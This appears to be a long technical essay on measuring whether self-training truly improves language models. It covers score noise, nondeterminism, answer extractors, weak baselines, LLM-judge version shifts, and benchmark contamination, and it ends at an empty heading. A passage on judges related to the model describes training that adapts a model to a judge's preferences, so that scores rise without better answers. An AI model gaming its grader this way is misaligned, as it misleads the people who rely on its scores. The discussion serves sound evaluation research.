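Chance can account for many of the small gains on small tests, but not for every gain. DeepScaleR, built on the same starting model, reached 37.0% on AIME'24 and improved significantly across the tests. Oat-Zero, which started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, raised accuracy on the 500 questions of MATH-500 from 64.3% to 79.4%. Chance cannot account for a gain of that size, since the standard deviations were at most half a point.

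The evidence that some gains were confined to AIME'24 is weaker. FastCuRL, another model built on the 1.5B model, gained 7.6 points on AIME'24 and 4.7 on AIME'25, and Hochlehnert and colleagues took the smaller gain as a sign of overfitting. But the gains differ by 2.9 points, which is about one standard error from prediction noise alone.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier. The same arithmetic applies to newer ones, although scores vary less if a model reliably answers nearly every question correctly.

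### Why temperature zero does not remove the noise

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. At zero it always takes the most probable next word, a method called greedy decoding, so its answers should in principle never vary. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. On a true-or-false test where solve rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, for example, switching to temperature zero makes the model get each question either always right or always wrong. The variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance from randomly sampling one answer per question, and repeating the questions can no longer reduce it.

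In practice, answers vary even at temperature zero. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, a computer gets 0 for (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ but 0.1 for 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰). Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes the changes in order between requests to batch size. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how it splits up the sums. The server would return the same answers if it received the same set of requests, but users can't control what other users send.

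These errors are tiny and matter only when two words are almost tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, and the two answers diverged from there. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found the same pattern across several models and types of hardware. The variation was negligible for words with probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

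Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes long chains of reasoning, accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.2 points on AIME'24 but only 1.0 on MATH-500. The two models that did not write long reasoning stayed below 2 points on both. Calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones almost eliminated the variation but took about twice the memory and time. Averaging 64 random samples per question also worked, keeping the standard deviation between setups on AIME'24 below 1 point for all four models. These models also date from 2025 or earlier, but Xu and colleagues still saw the effect in 2026. When they sent requests one at a time instead of 64 at once, the number of an untrained model's results that changed fell from 16 to 4 out of 200.

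Software can now prevent the batch effect by fixing the order of the sums. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version for SGLang, a widely used open-source program for running language models. Fixing the order makes a score repeatable, which helps with finding errors, but it doesn't make the score more accurate. Training changes the weights, so the next checkpoint gets different lucky and unlucky answers even with the same seed and hardware.

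### Luck in training

The paired p-value of 0.036 applies only to the two checkpoints compared. It is evidence that the second is better than the first, but another training run with the same method might have produced a worse checkpoint. A developer has to repeat the training to find out.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, spent weeks trying to raise a model's scores by improving the text used to teach it to reason in Greek before measuring how much scores varied between runs. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed. On the same 1,000 questions at temperature zero, the three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or method they had been trying to interpret. The standard deviation between runs was 4.4 points. They calculate that, with this much variation, reliably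 detecting a 6.3-point effect takes about 11 runs per method, and detecting a 3.2-point effect takes about 40.

Training results can vary much less than that. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) repeated a self-training method on Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, with three seeds. The standard deviation was at most 1.2 points on any test, well below the gains. In *MLToolBench* (2026), three reinforcement learning runs from the same checkpoint succeeded on 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8% of tasks.

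However, three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. If results follow a bell curve, a measured standard deviation of 1.2 points is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.6 to 7.5. In the Greek experiment, almost all the spread came from one bad run. A developer who happened to get three good runs would not have known that such failures occur.

### What a steady climb is worth

Suppose a developer scores a model before training and after each of three cycles, and the four scores differ only by chance. If the luck in each round is independent of the others, every order of the scores is equally likely. Four different scores can come in 24 orders, and only one rises throughout, so the probability of a steady climb is 1 in 24, or about 4%. The probability is 1 in 120 for five scores and 1 in 6 for three, so the rise from 60% to 64% to 67% in the opening example is weak evidence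 that the model improved.

The effects of luck in training carry over from round to round because each cycle starts with the previous cycle's weights. If evaluation were exact and each cycle were equally likely to raise or lower the model's true accuracy at random, all three steps would go up with a probability of 1 in 8, three times the figure for exchangeable scores. A real loop has luck in both training and evaluation, so the probability lies between the two. It is higher if the developer runs several loops and reports the one with the smoothest climb.

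Counting orders also ignores the size of the gains. Scores of 60.0%, 60.1%, 60.2% and 60.3% count the same as 60%, 64%, 67% and 70%. A better analysis uses the result on every question in every round. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired test to more than two sets of scores with repeated-measures analysis of variance, which separates differences between rounds from differences between questions. That analysis tests whether the rounds differ at all, so steadily falling scores would also give a low p-value. A test for an upward trend, chosen before anyone sees the scores, suits the claim better. Either test would also give a low p-value if the model stayed the same and the grader became more lenient in every round.

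## Changes in how answers are prompted and graded

Adding questions to a test reduces chance variation, but it doesn't correct a faulty measurement. If a grading program misses half of a model's correct answers, it will miss about half on a test of any length. The score can rise because training teaches the model to write answers the program recognises, or because somebody changes the program between rounds.

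### The same answer in a new place

Automatic grading usually starts with an answer extractor, code that searches a response for its final answer. Many extractors look for a box, which mathematicians use a formatting command to put around a result. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. When asked for a runner's average speed, the model Qwen2.5-7B ended with a plain sentence giving option B, 5 m/s. A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics put the letter B in a box. Both answers are right, but an extractor that reads only boxes marks the first one wrong.

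On 500 questions from this test, the box-only extractor shows a gain of 30.6 points from training. Lyu reread the same saved responses with a second extractor, which accepts a clearly stated answer inside or outside a box and applies the same rules to both models. The gain fell to 9.8 points. Lyu calls the difference the format gain:

format gain = gain with the original extractor − gain with the fixed extractor

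In this case the format gain is 20.8 points, or 68% of the reported gain. Lyu repeated the comparison on four pairs of starting and trained models, each with about seven billion weights, and on three multiple-choice tests outside the area the models had trained on. The average gain was 22.5 points with the original extractors and 4.0 with the fixed one, so 82% of the reported gain was format gain. The share was 86% when the prompt didn't ask for a boxed answer and still 79% when it did, because the trained models followed the request more often than the starting models did.

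Lyu's own extractor could have caused this result, so Lyu also had language models read 2,720 of the responses. Each prompt included the question and one response, but not the correct answer or the name of the model that wrote the response. Based on these readings, the share was 77%.

The 82% does not estimate how much published gains are inflated, because Lyu chose the prompts and applied some extractors to tests their developers had not used them on. Nearly all of the gain also came from extractors that look in the box first. A Qwen2.5-Math extractor that also accepts letters in ordinary text gave a gain of only 1.0 point on the 500 science questions, and it found answers that even Lyu's extractor had missed. Across all the models, tests and prompts, the extractors' largest and smallest gains for the same responses typically differed by 15 points.

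The format gain also nearly disappears if the starting model already writes its answers in the expected place. On two mathematics tests, both the starting and the trained models boxed at least 96% of their readable answers, and extractors that read only boxed answers showed almost no format gain. On a larger, 32-billion-weight model trained by a different method, the format share was about 2%. A developer can therefore check for the problem before training by counting how many of the starting model's responses yield an answer.

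Models tend to learn the answer format early in training. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tracked a small Qwen model's lenient accuracy, which counts a correct answer wherever it appears, and its strict accuracy, which also requires the expected format. Brief training raised strict accuracy from 5.0% to 17.5% and the share of responses in the expected format from 9.2% to 53.3%, while lenient accuracy changed much less. Over 2,000 further steps, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. By then, 98.3% of responses were in the expected format, and strict accuracy was also 40.8%.

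The model therefore got better at mathematics, but mostly after it had begun to learn the format. In a self-training loop with several evaluation rounds, the score gain after the first cycle is thus the most likely to reflect learning the format rather than better mathematics.

Du and colleagues also produced the early gain without any training. They identified patterns of internal activity that training had strengthened, most of them linked to layout, such as step breaks and answer markers, and boosted these patterns in the starting model. Strict accuracy rose to 19.2%, slightly above its level after the short training run, and lenient accuracy again changed only modestly.

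### Starting scores that are too low

In May 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu published an essay, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call Into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, about seven popular papers on reinforcement learning. Some of these papers reported gains from random rewards or from rewards based on the model's own confidence. Chandak and colleagues compared each paper's reported accuracy for its starting model with official figures or the standardized results of Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most of the papers reported a starting score well below these figures. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did under a better evaluation.

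One paper reported a starting accuracy of about 49% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. The paper reported gains of 28.8 points from training with gold labels and 26.5 points from training with majority votes, so a 15-point error in the starting score would account for more than half of either gain. Chandak and colleagues suspected several causes, all of which can be corrected without training: unsuitable answer formats and extractors, poor temperature settings, unequal limits on response length, and prompts without worked examples.

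In an online discussion of the essay, a reader objected that a better setup might raise the trained model's score as much as the untrained model's. If it added 15 points to both, a rise from 49% to 78% would become an equal rise from 64% to 93%. The essayists agreed that the ideal test would run every model under the same setup, but as far as they knew, the trained weights from the papers had not been released. They mainly argued that if changing the settings can raise accuracy this much, a similar rise after training is poor evidence of better reasoning. The reader concluded that the papers had given too little evidence for their claims, which does not mean the claims are false.

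Results from Hochlehnert and colleagues partly settle the disagreement. They tested Oat-Zero and two models that other developers had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning, tuning the settings for each. Oat-Zero scored 79.4% on MATH-500, and the other two scored 76.5% and 76.9%. None of the three came near 93%, and even the version that Qwen's developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions reached only 82.9%. The scores of both models therefore seem unlikely to rise by the same amount. The trained models still gain 12 to 15 points over the starting model, about half of the 28.8 points in the disputed paper. The comparison is rough because the trained models come from different projects, but it suggests that measuring the starting model poorly can make a real gain look twice as large.

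Giving both models the same prompt does not always make the comparison fair. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models did worse without their usual conversation format, while base models such as Qwen2.5-Math may do better without it. Changing the temperature alone moved some models' scores by up to 15 points, and changing the cutoff for improbable words moved them by up to 8. Self-training can make a shared prompt even less fair, because the trained model may have been trained on that exact prompt thousands of times. A limit on response length can also favour the trained model if the starting model reaches the limit before answering, an effect that Xu and colleagues measured.

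The remedy is to tune the starting model's prompt and settings as carefully as the trained model's, with the same number of trial prompts for each and with questions that are not in the test. The developer can then run both models under both prompts. Suppose the starting model scores 49% with the trained model's prompt and 64% with its own, while the trained model scores 77% with its own prompt and 76% with the starting model's. The gain is 28 points when both models use the trained model's prompt, and 13 points when each uses its best prompt. The 28-point figure is useful to someone who has to use the trained model's prompt, but the 13-point figure is better evidence about whether the model has learned to solve the problems.

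Chandak and colleagues acknowledged that it isn't entirely fair to compare a trained model that gets no worked examples in its prompt with a starting model that gets several. They argued that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat adding a few examples to the prompt. That is a reasonable standard if the claim is about new ability, but a developer who wants shorter prompts may value training that only replaces the examples.

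### More attempts and fewer refusals

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, discuss training in which a program checks each answer. They describe a recurring mismatch in which researchers report pass@k for the trained model but allow the starting model far fewer attempts. A model with a 30% chance of solving each question per attempt has a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@5 of 83%, so this comparison would show a gain of 53 points even if training had changed nothing. Tu and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the number of attempts for both models.

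They also retested seven trained models under matched conditions and compared 14 scores with the published ones. Eight scores fell and six rose, with an average fall of about 2 points. The largest change was Open-RS3's fall from 46.7% to 30.9% on AIME'24. This comparison covers only the trained models, whereas the one in Chandak and colleagues' essay covers only the starting models. Measuring how much a model gained from training requires retesting both.

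A model can also raise its score by guessing on questions it used to decline. For example, suppose a model answers 500 of 1,000 factual questions before training and gets 100 right, for a score of 10%. After training, it answers all 1,000, gets the same 100 right, and guesses correctly on 50 of the 500 it had declined. Its score rises to 15%, although it is no more accurate on the questions it answered before. If each right answer added a point and each wrong answer subtracted one, its score would have fallen from −300 to −700.

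Tu and colleagues observed a large change of this kind in models with 32 billion weights. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model left 2,492 factual questions unanswered. A related model, fine-tuned on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1, left 76 unanswered, and one trained with reinforcement learning left 63. Accuracy on the questions that all three attempted was nearly the same, at 17.4%, 17.5% and 17.1%. Almost all of the change appeared in the model trained on another model's text, so this is weak evidence about self-training. Some of the missing answers may also have been formatting failures, since Tu and colleagues counted any response without an extractable answer as unanswered.

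Fewer refusals can accompany a real improvement. DeepSeek-V3 left 480 questions unanswered and the reinforcement-trained DeepSeek-R1 left 81, but accuracy on the shared questions also rose, from 27.5% to 34.6%. An evaluator can distinguish a gain in accuracy from a drop in refusals by reporting the number of attempts in each round and the accuracy on questions the model attempted in every round.

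### Replacing the judge

For tasks with no single correct answer, evaluators often use a language model as the judge, and they replace it when a newer version comes out. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of several judges score the same machine-learning research proposals with the same prompt to measure how the scores changed. The table gives the results for the larger pools of 220 to 300 proposals.

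| Change of judge | Average shift, in standard deviations | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (could be chance) | 39% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 0.73 stricter | 27% |

If scores followed a bell curve and half of the proposals had passed a fixed mark before, a shift of 0.33 standard deviations would raise the pass rate to about 63%. The table also doesn't show that newer judges are always stricter, so evaluators cannot assume that upgrading the judge will lower scores.

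The 59% figure is hard to interpret because Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the 300 proposals the same score. Only about 20 proposals had a different score, so a tie-breaking rule had to fill at least 70 of the 90 places in the top 30%. The old judge was also inconsistent. When Zhang and Yang ran it again, 38% of its top group changed. In a separate analysis that allowed for this kind of noise, they attributed about 14 percentage points to the new version.

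Scores that no longer distinguish between proposals are clearer evidence of a broken judge. Mistral-Small 3.2 still wrote different comments on each proposal, and it listed more defects in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. It failed only when converting its assessment into a number. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored part of the spread in scores, and the problem did not appear when the same judge graded computer code. A judge that works well with one prompt or task therefore needs testing again on another.

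Zhang and Yang describe the possible failures with a simple model of how a judge arrives at a score:

score = g(w · z + b)

Here z is the judge's assessment of the proposal on criteria such as soundness and novelty, w is the weight it gives to each criterion, b is its general leniency, and g converts the total to the scoring scale. If only b changes, all the scores shift together and the evaluator can correct them. If w changes, some proposals change rank, and the evaluator has to rescore the old material. If g becomes almost flat, nearly everything gets the same score and the judge is useless for that task.

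Correcting for the average shift between judge versions may not be enough. The new version of Gemma was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of the proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third, although the average shift over all the proposals was close to zero. If a developer used the old version to score a model's weak early responses and the new version to score its stronger later ones, the change of judge would exaggerate the improvement.

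The test questions can change too. If a benchmark's maintainers remove 20 faulty questions that every model fails, a model with 300 correct answers rises from 60% (300 of 500) to 62.5% (300 of 480). People can also confuse tests with similar names. The reader who questioned Chandak and colleagues' essay had found an official accuracy of 55.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but that figure was for the full MATH test, while the 64.3% was for MATH-500, a subset of it.

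Software appears to matter less, at least in a small comparison by Hochlehnert and colleagues. They ran two models on AIME'24 with two evaluation programs. The first model scored 26.6% with both programs, while the second scored 22.2% with one program and 17.7% with the other. Each figure averages only three runs of 30 questions, so chance could explain the 4.5-point difference.

### Finding out what changed

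When a judge's scores move, either the judge or the responses it scores may have changed. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tells these apart using anchors, a fixed set of responses that people have already scored. The current judge rescores them from time to time. Because the anchors and their human scores stay the same, any lasting change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores must come from the judge.

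Li designed the method for commercial products that evaluators monitor continuously. It keeps a running number for each scoring criterion and each direction of change, starting at 1. To look for growing leniency, it multiplies the number after each rescored anchor by

1 + λ(g − g₀)

where g is the judge's current gap from the human score, g₀ is its average gap at the start, and λ sets how strongly one observation counts. If the judge hasn't changed, these factors average 1, and the chance that the number ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100. With five criteria and two directions there are ten such numbers, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 10%, however often the evaluator looks. An ordinary significance test, repeated after every observation, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

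A second monitor checks the product's own scores for a decline. If the anchors raise an alarm first, or shortly after the second monitor does, the method attributes the change to the judge. Li tested the method on responses from AI assistants by switching the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. The anchors revealed the switch in all 60 simulated runs, and in 50 of 60 when the test was repeated with text summaries.

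A harder test used a stricter scoring prompt, which lowered the scores and made the product seem worse. The method correctly identified a change of judge in 110 of 120 runs on the assistant responses. It failed badly with too few anchors. One trial artificially shifted the judge's scores and used only 50 anchors, rescored at long intervals. The method wrongly attributed the shift to the product in 48 of 60 runs in which only the judge had changed.

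The method needs some adjustment for self-training. Its second monitor detects declining quality, but the claim here is that quality rises. A developer who tests a model once per training cycle can also rescore all the anchors at every round, without waiting for evidence to build up. More importantly, Li designed the rule to return "judge" whenever the judge changes, even if the product has changed too. Both had changed in half of the 120 runs with the stricter prompt. Evidence that the judge changed is therefore a reason to doubt a rising score, but the model may still have improved.

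An unchanged judge can become less accurate even when its scores on the anchors stay stable. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, point out that a judge can lose agreement with human graders just because the material it scores has changed. Self-training changes that material in every cycle. If a judge overrates long answers and the model's answers grow longer, the model's scores will rise while the anchors' scores stay the same. People therefore need to grade a fresh sample of responses from each round.

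PromptOps handles this loss of agreement by rewriting the judge's prompt as human feedback comes in. In the standard setup, the prompt could be rewritten six times in 500 conversation turns. A rewrite can make current scores more accurate, but scores from before and after it are comparable only if the new prompt also grades the old responses.

### Judges related to the model

Kleinkop and colleagues cite earlier research showing that language models tend to favour text from their own model family. A constant preference would not by itself create a gain. If a judge adds 5 points to a related model's score in every round, the difference between rounds stays the same. The preference matters when training increases its effect on scores. Training that rewards the features a judge favours will make those features more common in the model's responses. If the same judge, or a closely related one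 with the same preferences, then measures progress, the score will rise whether or not the responses become more accurate.

Developers often deliberately use automatic evaluation both to monitor a model's progress and to guide its further training, as in the general scheme that Yang and colleagues describe. Having the model grade itself adds another problem. The model's weights change in every cycle, so each round has a different grader even if the developer keeps the grading prompt the same.

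It is less certain how much a model gains by suiting a particular judge. Zhang and Yang had a language model revise 40 research proposals over six rounds in response to a judge's comments. That judge's scores rose by 0.30 standard deviations, even when it graded the final versions afresh. Judges from another model family found only a small difference between these revisions and general revisions made without the judge's comments, and that difference could have been due to chance. Zhang and Yang therefore found no sign that the revisions had exploited the judge's peculiarities. But the experiment could have missed an effect of up to about a quarter of a standard deviation. It also changed only the text of the proposals, whereas repeated training on a judge's rewards gives a model far more opportunity to adapt to that judge.

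Before the first round, an evaluator should choose a judge from a different family that has played no part in the training. Switching to an independent judge halfway through could itself change the scores. When Zhang and Yang compared judges from different families on the same proposals, the judges' average scores differed by up to 1.6 standard deviations.

### Regrading the saved responses

If the developer has saved every response, the remedy for a changed grader is to grade all the rounds again with a single grader. Suppose the team in the opening example switched to a more lenient grader before the last round. It can then grade all the responses with the old grader and again with the new one:

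| Grading | Before training | After one cycle | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Old grader throughout | 60% | 64% | 64% |
| New grader throughout | 63% | 67% | 67% |

Under both graders, scores rose 4 points from the first cycle and did not rise from the second. The final 3 points came from switching graders. When the judge is a language model, the evaluator should keep its version and prompt fixed and mix answers from different rounds, as Campbell and Stanley suggested for essays. The judge should also grade every answer more than once, since its scores vary from run to run. Tu and colleagues recommend grading the same responses under several versions of the judge's prompt and reporting how much the scores vary.

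Regrading usually takes little compute compared with training. Lyu ran the analysis of saved responses on a laptop. But a grader that stays the same can still be less accurate in some rounds than in others. In a small trial with a Llama model, training moved many answers to places that Lyu's fixed extractor did not search, and the score measured with that extractor fell by 19 points. Reporting how often the grader finds an answer in each round, or adding a second grader that works differently, would reveal this problem. If the two graders give conflicting results about whether the model improved, people should read a sample of the responses.

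Regrading can't correct for a change in the prompt, the temperature or the limit on response length, because the model would have written different responses under the other settings. It also can't supply answers to questions that were missing from the earlier rounds. In those cases, the developer has to rerun the earlier checkpoints under the current conditions. For a model behind a commercial service, that is possible only while the provider still offers the old version.

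## Test questions in the training data

Keeping the questions and the grader fixed makes two evaluation rounds comparable, but it can't show whether a model worked out its answers or remembered them from its training data. Test questions in the training data can make scores too high in every round, and in a self-training loop they can also make scores rise from one round to the next.

### How test questions reach the model

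The largest source of leaked test questions is pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, much of it from the web. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a way to find these leaks. The researchers gave four base models, which have had little training beyond this stage, a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Base models normally continue such a list with more questions, but Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next questions in the actual test, in order and with the correct answers, although none of them appeared in its prompt. It also reproduced the misspelling "examble" from one of the test questions.

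Over many such runs, ERNIE wrote out 96% of the 164 programming problems that OpenAI's researchers had written by hand to keep them out of Codex's training data, and 80% of GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base wrote out 9% of the programming problems and 0.8% of GSM8K. Marking every leaked question wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 tests from 85.2% to 68.6% and moved it from first to last among the four models. This adjustment is harsh, since ERNIE could surely have solved some of those questions without having seen them.

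Filtering training data for quality can increase the share of leaked test questions in it. Developers often use a small model to pick out high-quality web pages, and *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) found that such filters tend to give leaked test questions very high scores.

Test questions can also leak in during fine-tuning. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024) describes how this can happen indirectly through synthetic data, the extra exercises that developers have language models write. Sometimes the questions are copied directly. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a test of logic puzzles, in the reinforcement learning data for Olmo 3. The model's developers had reported ZebraLogic scores and have since corrected the error.

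Evaluating a commercial model can leak the test, because the provider receives the questions. *Data Laundering* (2024) cites a review in which about 42% of the papers examined had exposed test data to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Exposure leads to contamination only if the provider later trains on the questions. In a self-training loop, the developer controls this step. If the developer saves the first round's mistakes and adds corrected versions to the next batch of training text, the second round partly tests memory.

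Test questions are hardest to notice when they enter the training data through the model's own outputs. A model that has memorised a test question may write it out while generating training text, and a filter for correct answers will keep it. The developer could then search all the human-written data in the loop without finding the question. According to *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning made models much better at recalling false facts they had invented during that same training. The effect was strongest for facts invented in response to hard questions. Training would presumably strengthen a half-remembered test answer in the same way.

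### How many copies it takes

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured how the number of copies of a test in the training data affects a model's score on that test. They trained small models, with 34 million to 344 million weights, from scratch on web text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. Models trained on up to 10 copies scored about the same as models trained on none, but at around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training text, far more than most accidental leaks would amount to.

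The researchers then reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, and every model's accuracy fell to 0.04% or less. They concluded that the gains came from memorising the text rather than learning mathematics. That is right for these models, but the uncontaminated ones could solve almost none of the problems either. A model large enough to learn mathematics might learn something more general from the same copies.

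A leak can leave a trace in a model's weights long before it affects the score. Schaeffer and colleagues also measured how well each model predicted the words of the reference solutions. Almost all the models trained on a single copy of the solutions predicted them better than the researchers estimate a model of any size could after training only on the clean text.

A model may have memorised a test solution too weakly to reproduce it reliably. If it gives each correct next word of a 200-word solution a probability of 99%, its chance of reproducing the whole solution is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If training raises the probability of each word to 99.9%, that chance rises to about 82%, although the model has learned nothing new about the problem.

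Self-training could turn a model's occasional recall of test answers into reliable recall, because sharpening, like a low sampling temperature, favours the answers to which the model already gives the highest probability. When Schaeffer and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 1, the scores of lightly contaminated models roughly halved, while those of heavily contaminated models fell by a factor of up to 40.

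### Old leaks and new gains

Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, tested whether later training can bring back the effect of leaked test questions after it seems to have faded. They continued the pretraining of four models, with 0.5 billion to 4 billion weights, on 25 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). In one version, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the GSM8K test and of MBPP, a test of short Python exercises. The contaminated models' scores jumped when the questions appeared in training, then fell back to about the level of the clean models.

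Both versions then had the same further training, either fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, on data that contained no test questions. The gap reopened, with the contaminated models ahead by more than 2 points in all but one comparison and by up to 4 points. If a developer had started measuring just before this stage, the scores would have risen partly because of the leak, even though all the data used in the loop was clean.

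Each of these gaps is uncertain on its own, so the evidence is that nearly all of them are in the same direction. With GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, the difference between two models has a 95% margin of error of roughly 4 points, and the researchers did not measure how much the results vary between training runs.

Reinforcement learning also put the contaminated models ahead on two tests that had not leaked, so some of the benefit may have been real learning. One, GSM-Plus, consists of altered GSM8K questions, so the leak could have helped there too. The other, HumanEval (OpenAI's 164 handwritten problems), is better evidence of real learning.

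Further training can also erase memorised answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's separate training set, models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test got better at predicting its solutions, while those that had seen more than 10 got worse because they forgot some of what they had memorised. Contamination from before the first round can therefore make scores rise faster, level off or fall. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that rewards unrelated to correctness also brought out memorised answers in Qwen models, which relates to the experiments in the next section.

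### Questions that are nearly the same

Learning to solve a training question can be enough to solve a test question, even if the two share no wording. Spiesberger and colleagues call such a training question a semantic duplicate, and they call training on such material soft contamination. They looked for duplicates in Olmo 3's published training data, searching all of the post-training data and 1% of the pretraining data. A program picked out the passages closest in meaning to each test question, and language models judged whether they were duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 76% of a set of problems from the programming contest site CodeForces.

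The MBPP figure is less alarming than it sounds. One problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and its duplicate is ordinary code that does this. Any large collection of Python programs would contain something similar even if MBPP had never existed. The important question is whether training on such code raises a model's score more than its ability.

Spiesberger and colleagues split MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, into two halves. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on new versions of the questions in one half, with solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, about as high as on the half used to make the training data. On True Detective, a related test based on detective stories, accuracy stayed between 28% and 30%. The researchers call this shallow generalization, meaning that the gain extends to unseen questions from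 the same test but not to related tests. A developer who checked for leaks by holding back half of the benchmark would have missed this one.

The True Detective result is weak evidence, because random guessing scores about 24% and the test may have been too hard to show an improvement. Training on rewritten logic puzzles barely helped on ZebraLogic and sometimes lowered the score. Training on rewritten MBPP problems raised accuracy on HumanEval, a different set of coding problems, from 55% to 67%.

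Another experiment used a more realistic number of duplicates. The researchers estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP question. They put four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR questions into a set of 10,000 examples and trained three models on it. After ten passes, the models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 questions than models trained on clean examples. Four duplicates was realistic for a single question, but because all 125 questions were duplicated, the duplicates made up 5% of the data. For Olmo 3, more than half of the gap arose because the clean model's accuracy fell between the fifth and tenth passes.

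### Training on the test itself

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, deliberately trained models on test questions. They used reinforcement learning with gold labels to train one copy of a model on a benchmark's official training set and another copy on its test set, then scored both on the test set. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Test | Before training | Trained on the training set | Trained on the test set |
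|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| GSM8K | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% |
| DeepScaler (mathematics) | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% |

Seeing the test in advance made almost no difference. With ordinary fine-tuning it made a large one: on MATH, the same model scored at most 42% after fine-tuning on the training set and 64% after fine-tuning on the test set. (Both are below its score before training.)

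Chen, Zhang and colleagues argue that the benchmarks are at fault when models do as well on unseen questions as on practised ones, because the two sets are probably very similar. A high score on the unseen questions is then weak evidence of how far the learning extends. They also trained five models, each on a different difficulty level of MATH. The five had nearly identical average scores, but the models trained on easy problems did worse on hard ones. On HeadQA, training on just a tenth of the training set raised accuracy from 52.2% to 72.9%, so much of the gain may come from learning the style of the exam.

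The training method may also explain part of the result. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model never sees a reference solution, only a reward for each of its attempts, which carries little information about any particular question. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast. Adding test questions with worked answers to the fine-tuning data raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average over six tests by a further 8.8 points, while adding test questions to a short run of reinforcement learning had no significant effect. Leaked solutions therefore seem to inflate scores more than leaked questions do, at least in short runs. But avoiding the test set doesn't show that an improvement is broad, because training on the official training set can produce the same rise.

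### Practising on unlabelled test questions

Test-time training methods such as TTRL deliberately train a model on the questions it has to answer, without using the gold labels. This can be legitimate, for example when a company only needs answers to 500 particular questions. Accuracy on those 500 is then the right measure, but it doesn't show how well the model would answer other questions.

Leaked answers can raise a model's score even when the developer withholds the labels from training. Suppose a model recalls a leaked answer in 40% of its attempts at a question and spreads the rest over many wrong answers. The leaked answer wins the majority vote, and training on the winning answer makes it the model's usual answer, so the score rises.

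The number of questions and how often the model practises them probably affect how narrow the gain is. A developer can measure this by splitting the test at random, having the model practise on one half, and scoring it on both. If the practised half gains 12 points and the other half gains 11, most of the improvement carries over to similar questions, but if the other half gains only 2, most of it doesn't. The MuSR experiment shows why a related but different test is still necessary.

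### How SWE-bench Verified lost its meaning

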